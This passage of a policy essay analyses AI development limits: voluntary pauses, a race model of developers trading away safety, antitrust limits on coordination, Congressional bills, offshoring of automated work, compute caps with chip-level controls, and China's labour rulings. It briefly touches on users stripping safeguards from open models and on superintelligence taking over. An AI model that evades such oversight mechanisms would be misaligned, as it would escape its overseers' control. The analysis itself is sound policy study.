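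Three days later, Anthropic also changed its terms to forbid customers from using Claude to build new attacks on widely used cryptography, according to *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* (Constantin, 2026). Martin notes that the change followed reports of pressure on AI companies from the National Security Agency, so it is hard to say how voluntary the ban was.

The public can't yet tell which systems are weak, and outside cryptographers can't check the findings or use them to design repairs. The ban also stops honest researchers from using Claude for a kind of testing that Anthropic and OpenAI call best practice in cryptography. These restrictions give everyone time to switch to newer standards that the findings don't affect. The two companies moved their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

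It is too early to know whether the secret will be kept. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently within months, so a third could too. The joint statement notes that "American labs are not the only research labs". If either company had published, the other's silence would have achieved little.

### Stopping development: the promise to pause

Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors continued wouldn't have helped anyone. According to Time, the new policy still commits Anthropic to delay development if its leaders think both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

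The old promise lasted about two and a half years and ended as competition intensified. Anthropic never announced a pause under it, so it cost the company little. In the month the promise ended, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at great expense. The two decisions may differ because refusing a customer costs revenue, while a developer that pauses could lose its place among the leaders.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, though, and no outside body can enforce them.

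### Why racing developers give up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, formally models an argument similar to Kaplan's. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. If the AI isn't safe, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e, or *enmity*, measures how much a team minds losing.

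Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.6. Winning is then worth nearly 0.6 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the follower overtakes. The leader can prevent this by cutting its safety level to 0.4. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth less to it than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets from letting the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

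In a race like this, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, a measure of how much the teams care about who wins, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If instead the teams care less about who wins and e falls to 0.2, the leader's original lead is large enough for full safety.

The number of teams matters because the best two are usually closer in capability when there are more teams. What the teams know about each other matters too. The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2.

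| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, even its own | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% | 61% |

Only a team that knows where it stands can tell whether cutting safety would decide the race, and when a rival is just behind, it would. That knowledge also lets a team with a big lead take more care over safety, but in these cases it adds more danger in close races than it removes in one-sided ones.

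A common rule would help both teams in the two-team example. If both had to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, the leader could choose 1 and still win. The outcome would be worth 1 instead of 0.4 to the leader, and 0.5 instead of 0.2 to the follower.

The model assumes one race with one winner, but real developers sell competing models year after year and can lose a few months without losing everything. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down. Moonshot's cuts are a small counterexample, because they reduced the danger a little and left its AI model competitive at coding.

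### "We stop if they stop"

A developer that would lose too much by pausing alone can promise to pause if its rivals do. OpenAI made an unusual promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, saying it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and would help it. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival was close enough and careful enough, so the promise was easy to avoid keeping.

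If two developers each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep working indefinitely without breaking their promises. To prevent this, they need a date or an event that starts the pause for both at once.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies other developers, who pause related work too. They all resume once adequate precautions are in place. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or the law.

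Whatever triggers the pact, developers have to promise something that others can observe, such as a limit on computing power. But a pact that banned only larger models would still allow large gains in capability. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on its Kimi product site, describing it as a version of K3 with much more computing power spent on later training. K3.1 Pro's hacking score was more than double K3's, although Moonshot had not built a new model from scratch. The pact would therefore have to cover initial training, later training, and models that a company uses only internally.

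An independent auditor or a government institute could inspect a company's records and tell its rivals only whether it had kept to the limit. Rivals shouldn't do the checking themselves, since they would learn each other's secrets. In the race model, knowing a rival's capability usually makes the race more dangerous.

The parties also need a way to respond to cheating. The simplest response is to resume work, but the cheat keeps its lead. Suppose the pause is worth 12 to each company, and each month of secret work is worth 3 to a cheat. Inspectors visit monthly, and the pact ends when they find a breach. If each visit has a 50% chance of exposing the cheat, the secret work lasts two months on average, and the cheat gains 6, which is less than the 12 it puts at risk. If the chance is 20%, the work lasts five months on average, and the cheat gains 15, which is more than the 12. A deposit that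 a company would forfeit for cheating could make up for weaker inspections, if someone other than the competitors held the money.

### When an agreement becomes collusion

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on what they will sell, when, or at what price. If several developers agreed to delay their models, citing safety, customers would get less than they would under competition. The developers might also save money, so a regulator could reasonably suspect that safety was a pretext.

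A sincere concern for safety may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although all three had the technology to do so.

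A company that decides on a limit alone faces much less antitrust risk, even if its rivals later copy it. Public offers to restrain competition are riskier. In 2004 the head of Valassis, an American publisher of coupon inserts, used a call with investors to signal that the company would stop fighting for market share if its only rival cooperated. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude. An AI developer's statement that "we will pause if our competitors do" has a similar form, although a court might judge it differently because its purpose isn't to raise prices.

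If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had jointly refused to supply autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have found it harder to replace them but could have accused them of an illegal boycott. Their agreement to keep cryptographic methods secret is less open to that accusation, because it doesn't limit what the companies sell and they consulted the government about it.

The lightest exemption would extend the treatment American law already gives to registered joint research. Courts weigh the benefits of such projects against the harm to competition, and a successful plaintiff can recover actual damages but not triple damages. That would reduce the legal risk without removing it. A stronger model is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government approves and supervises. The government used that provision to coordinate medical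 supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Amodei, the Pentagon also threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards, which might make developers wary of relying on it.

An exemption from competition law for safety agreements should, at a minimum, be limited to named dangers, expire on a set date and exclude agreements on prices. Otherwise the largest companies could use it to keep new competitors out. Developers can also jointly ask Congress for a binding limit, since American competition law generally allows companies to lobby together.

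### Does holding back alone help?

Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic takes part, so careful developers should be among those who build it. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the company's dropped promise to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), and the centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Such a mixed group probably agrees more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what the company should do instead.

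The Pentagon's eight new suppliers are evidence for Anthropic's argument that when one developer steps back, another takes its place. Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends on why the rival is less careful. In the two-team example, if the leader keeps its safety level at 0.8 and accepts defeat, the follower doesn't have to cut safety as much to win. It wins with a safety level of nearly 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 40%.

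The result reverses if the follower believes there is no danger and takes no precautions. The leader can then win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which leaves at least an 80% chance of disaster, but if the leader steps back, disaster is certain. A company that justifies racing this way is claiming that its rivals take no precautions because they see no danger, and that it would still be more careful than them after giving up most of its own precautions. Moonshot removed hacking material without any law requiring it, which is some evidence against this claim, though the cuts were modest.

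Restraint by one company can also show regulators what is feasible. After Anthropic published its policy in 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework within months, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. A California law signed in September 2025 has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. Governments were asking for the same thing, so Anthropic may not have caused all this, but legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. Moonshot's figures also give regulators an estimate of what removing dangerous material achieves and a reason not to accept that measure as sufficient.

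A company that withdraws a promise weakens the example it set. Anthropic could have said in 2023 that its promise to pause depended on what rivals did. Legislators would then have known they couldn't rely on the promise, and rivals would have known what Anthropic wanted from them.

### What Congress might require

Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals by early December 2026, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

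| Proposal | What it adds or leaves out |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act's approval rule would matter most if the regulator were short of staff. A model that needs approval stays unreleased while officials examine it. If the government can only block releases, a developer can release the model before officials finish examining it. The release of an open-weight model can't be undone, because people who have downloaded the model can keep using it.

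Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly allow the government to slow development itself, and its evaluators could do the checking that a mutual pause requires. The draft also contains the liability clause for unintended actions, and it has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Anthropic's promise to pause was about that old in the spring of 2025, and it ended less than a year later.

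All three proposals would hold American rivals to the same rules, which, judging by the race model, is better for every team than racing. They would also give broad discretion to an executive branch that punished Anthropic for refusing two uses of its model. A regulator that can block a release for being too dangerous could also approve one that its developer would have preferred to restrict. The main provisions would not protect a company that wanted to be more careful than the government.

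## Limits across borders

If Congress passed one of these bills, it couldn't order Moonshot, in Beijing, to stop training its next model. It could limit how American schools, hospitals and offices use that model, but some of their work might then move to places where those limits don't apply.

*Leakage* is the movement of a restricted activity to a place, firm or tool that the limit does not cover. How much leakage to expect depends mainly on whether the task must be done where the customer is.

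| Task | Where someone must do it | What could still move |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom teaching | In the room with the pupils | Tutoring and marking |
| Nursing | At the bedside | Watching monitors, advice by phone |
| Driving | On the road | Supervising a driverless car from a screen |
| Coding | Anywhere | Nearly all of it |
| Call handling | Anywhere with a good connection | Nearly all of it |
| Document work | Anywhere | Everything except a signature that needs a local licence |

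A limit on automation is easier to enforce when the work has to be done within the state's borders. A state that requires a human nurse on every ward can send inspectors to check, and the hospital can't move its patients abroad to avoid the rule. If the state instead barred its software firms from writing code with AI, their customers could buy code from firms in other countries. A licence can tie part of a movable task to a place. For example, a court may accept briefs only from lawyers admitted to practise there, so a brief can be drafted abroad, but a lawyer admitted to that court must still take responsibility for it.

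### Call centres

Companies were moving call handling between countries long before AI could do any of it. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, finds in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centres used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release they have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing.

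The Philippines looks like an exception. Its contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) reports that the industry's association says AI is helping the business. The association has an interest in reassuring clients and recruits, but its figures and Revelio's can both be right. They cover different periods, and a country can gain jobs in a shrinking industry if work moves there from more expensive places.

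AI may even encourage that movement. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. The same article cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. A government that wants to protect its call handlers therefore has to consider competition from workers abroad who use AI, as well as from AI itself.

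JC Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the Straits Times article, warns that AI may have displaced some workers despite the Philippine growth, since firms might have hired faster without it. The country's wider outsourcing industry has cut its target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at best, though Punongbayan thinks this is partly because the old target was too ambitious.

### Barring AI from a service that can move

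Suppose companies in one jurisdiction receive 10 million customer calls a year. Each local agent handles 10,000 of them at a total cost of $10 a call, so the work employs 1,000 people. AI can handle a call for $4, or $4.50 if the company buys the service from abroad. Foreign agents couldn't compete in the past because few spoke the language, but with live AI translation they can handle a call for $7. Assume that competition makes companies pass every saving on to customers, that the number of calls stays the same, and that automated calls need no staff.

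| Rule | Price per call | Local agents | Calls imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Local firms may not use AI to answer calls | $4.50 | 0 | 10 million |
| Whoever serves local customers must have a person answer | $7.00 | 0 | 10 million |
| That person must also be in the jurisdiction | $10.00 | 1,000 | 0 |

If a ban binds only local firms, the 1,000 agents it is meant to protect all still lose their jobs. Customers also pay 50 cents more per call than they would with no limit, and local AI firms lose $40 million a year in sales.

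If the rule also covers services sold into the jurisdiction, callers still reach a person, which satisfies anyone who objects on principle to being served by a machine. But that person can work in Manila, so the rule doesn't save local jobs. Saving them also requires a rule about where the work is done, and customers then pay $60 million a year more than they would with no limit, or $60,000 for each job.

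The assumed saving of 60% may be too high. Revelio Labs reports that the head of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, expects AI agents to cut customer support costs by 25% to 50%. At 50%, an automated call from abroad would cost $5.50, and the work would still leave the jurisdiction. At 25%, it would cost $8. Human agents abroad would then be cheaper, so the calls would go to them whether or not the jurisdiction banned AI.

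A country that exports the service can't protect itself this way. Philippine call centres work largely for foreign companies. If the Philippines banned AI in call centres, those companies would use AI in another country instead, and the Philippines can't control what Americans buy.

American proposals already apply where the customer is. The Office of Senator Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025) summarises a Senate bill that would require companies to disclose at the start of a contact that a machine is handling it. Customers dealing with a machine or an agent abroad could ask for an immediate transfer to a person in the United States. Because the transfer is optional, customers who want a quick answer from a machine could still get one.

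In March, the FCC (2026), which regulates American telephone companies, asked for comments on similar transfer rights and on keeping some sensitive calls in the country. It is also considering capping the share of calls that foreign centres handle, possibly at 30%, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Limit Offshore Customer Service* (2026). Such a cap would not restrict automation, so a phone company might comply by replacing its foreign agents with software in the United States.

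### Models that anyone can download

Work withheld from one AI tool can also move to another. A developer that sells access to its model through its own service can see what customers do with it, refuse some requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded it. Keep The Future Human points out that users can remove most of the safeguards, and generally do.

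The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. The length of task that leading models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If the lag is six months, the best open model could finish tasks about a third as long as the best closed one could, or roughly a day and a half of a person's work instead of a week. The gap can be smaller for particular skills. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 in British hacking tests.

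A developer that withholds a dangerous new capability may therefore give the world some months to prepare. The lag does not help in this way with call handling or marking essays, because a model released months earlier may already be good enough.

A limit on the user works the same way whichever model the user has. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines still needs a licence, employs nurses and keeps records, so an inspector can find out who decides on treatment. California's rule that school staff must be human likewise applies whether the software comes from OpenAI or from a free download. Control is weakest when the user is a private person, because no licensing department will know if, for example, a teenager uses a downloaded model as a therapist.

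Keep The Future Human proposes that governments restrict which powerful models developers may publish, much as they restrict details of nuclear technology. This could control later models but not the models people already have. It would also make everyone more dependent on the few companies that own the best systems, a tension the essay acknowledges.

### Washington against the states

The federal government can also override a state's limit, which is called *preemption*. The Trump administration has tried to do this for a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to fight state AI laws. It also barred states with AI laws the administration considered "onerous" from receiving some federal broadband money. In March 2026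 the White House asked Congress for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

None of these is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed every step, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws. EPIC is right that a president can't repeal them by order. A federal agency can sometimes override state law, but only through a binding regulation that Congress has authorized it to make, not through a policy statement.

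Lawsuits may lead a state to weaken its limits on AI even without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC says the new law drops many of the original's safety and testing requirements.

Congress could settle the question, and the leading sponsors of federal legislation have moved towards leaving states more power. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan proposed making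 the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, doesn't expect that to end the patchwork of state rules. The president can also veto a bill.

As of December 2026, no federal statute generally overrides state AI laws. Laws that reserve tasks for people are less vulnerable to federal override than laws about developers, because they bind the school or the employer. The FRONTIER Act expressly allows state rules on organisations and people who use AI, so California could keep refusing to employ software as a teacher.

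Businesses that want one national rule reasonably object to complying with fifty state rules. A national limit would also reduce leakage, because a document-processing firm could no longer avoid a strict state's limit by moving to a lax state. But none of these bills sets a national limit on automating office work, and the firm could still move abroad to avoid one.

### What an international limit needs

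No higher government can impose a rule on countries that reject it. An agreement between countries must therefore restrict an act that all of them can define, include a way to detect breaches, and give each country a reason to stay in.

Some acts are much easier to define than others. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) mentions the American ban on lawn darts in 1988, which was simple because anyone can recognise a lawn dart. It also cites UNESCO's recommendation against using AI for social scoring, a practice that outsiders may struggle to observe. A United Nations resolution urges countries to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but each government judges its own systems, so the resolution rules out very little that a government wants to do.

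### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, powers including the United States and Russia blocked negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules or open to negotiating them, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

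Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty but still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding.

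The United States prefers voluntary norms for autonomous weapons, while Russia argues that the laws of war already cover them. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, but they don't clearly require a person to choose each target. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants new rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over force.

That phrase is hard to turn into a definition. UN guidance describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A weapon would fall outside that description if an officer approved a new target every ten seconds, even though the officer would be deciding almost nothing. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because a software update can make a remotely flown drone autonomous without changing anything an inspector could see. An army has a strong reason to install such an update when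 its radio links are being jammed.

Løvold concludes that supporters will have to work outside the convention. Countries did that with landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and five countries that border Russia decided in 2025 to leave it. A treaty among willing countries might still stigmatise autonomous killing, but it would not bind the armies most likely to do it.

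### A limit on computing power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would limit computation, which is easier to count. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes an indefinite hard limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a single neural network, and another on how fast the network runs. Aguirre argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from AI without systems that outperform human experts across the board.

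His reference point for training is about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. He estimates that such a model needs 560 trillion operations to produce one token, and that seven tokens a second keep up with human thought. Multiplying the two gives a speed of about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

A high limit on training compute is easier to police than a low one, because large training runs are hard to hide. If one AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 2,900 chips for 100 days. A run of 10²⁷ operations in the same time takes about 290,000 chips, which would draw about as much electricity as 300,000 American homes.

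Hardware could make cheating harder still. In one design, each chip would keep a tamper-resistant count of the computations it performs. In another, each chip would stop running unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. Either way, inspectors wouldn't have to trust the owner's records. Keep The Future Human suggests that the United States develop such mechanisms by building on its chip subsidies and export controls. But a government that had the chips in its own laboratory might find a way to disable these mechanisms.

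The most serious technical objection is that developers keep learning to do more with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a fixed limit allows a model that would originally have needed eight times as much. Aguirre himself points out that training can take considerably less if a developer starts from an existing model. Countries would have to keep lowering the limit and agree on each change. They would also need to agree on how to count computation, since a chip's measured performance can vary tenfold or more with the precision of its arithmetic.

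A limit on each network doesn't restrict how many copies a company runs. A thousand agents could each stay within the limit and together do the work of a large laboratory.

The proposal is also dated. When Aguirre wrote it in September 2024, he could say that no general-purpose system outperformed top experts at their own work, and he wanted to stop AI development near that point. AI has since proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades. An agreement today would have to either withdraw models people use every day or set the limit high enough to allow much of what he feared.

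Keep The Future Human offers countries a reason to stay in an agreement to limit AI. It argues that a race between the United States and China would only determine which of them superintelligence takes over first. A government that believed this would want the limit out of self-interest, but one that expected to control its systems would not. If Washington could switch off the chips, China would also have good reason to make its own.

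Even if countries obeyed a limit, it would not reserve any particular task for people. Models well below the frontier can answer calls and mark essays, so a country that wanted people to do that work would still need to regulate the work itself.

### Does China hold back?

Opponents of limits in the United States often say that China will not hold back. On employment, it partly does.

A court in Hangzhou ordered a company to pay 260,000 yuan, a little under $40,000, to an employee it had dismissed after AI took over his work, according to Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal*. Decisions in Guangzhou and Beijing went the same way. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when a major change in circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out. The reasoning in these cases was that adopting AI is a company's own choice rather than a change imposed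 on it. French law, by contrast, lists technological change among the valid economic grounds for dismissal.

The rulings coincide with government policy. Toyo Keizai Online's *AI大国を目指す中国が｢AIリストラ｣を許さない理由* (2026), a Japanese version of a New York Times article, treats them as a sign of what the government wants. In October the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines with 18 tasks, including creating jobs with AI, reducing displacement and setting up a way to assess the risks to employment (Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026)). Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, AI should go first to sectors that are dangerous or short of workers, while officials carefully manage its scope and pace in labour-intensive industries. EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption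 With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) reports that employers should also give advance notice of large deployments and help workers move to other jobs.

Guidelines are weaker than law, and China's leaders are also promoting AI. Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, describes workers as vulnerable because leaders are pushing AI adoption while the economy is sluggish.

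The court rulings also leave employers a good deal of room to automate. A company that saved 130,000 yuan a year by using AI for one post would recover the Hangzhou payment in two years. A company that stops hiring, rather than dismissing workers, has nobody to compensate. Chinese labour law also allows large layoffs after a major technological innovation, if the employer has first tried changing workers' contracts and follows the required procedure.

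So China mostly restrains dismissals and the pace of change, rather than the use of AI. A company in Hangzhou can give a clerk's work to software if it finds the clerk another post, and its foreign competitors still face the same cheap service. China's policy is nevertheless evidence against the claim that a country competing hard in AI can't protect workers from it without falling behind. But China has its own reasons to avoid mass unemployment and can act on them without a treaty. These cases don't help to show whether it would accept a limit on the computing power behind its best models.
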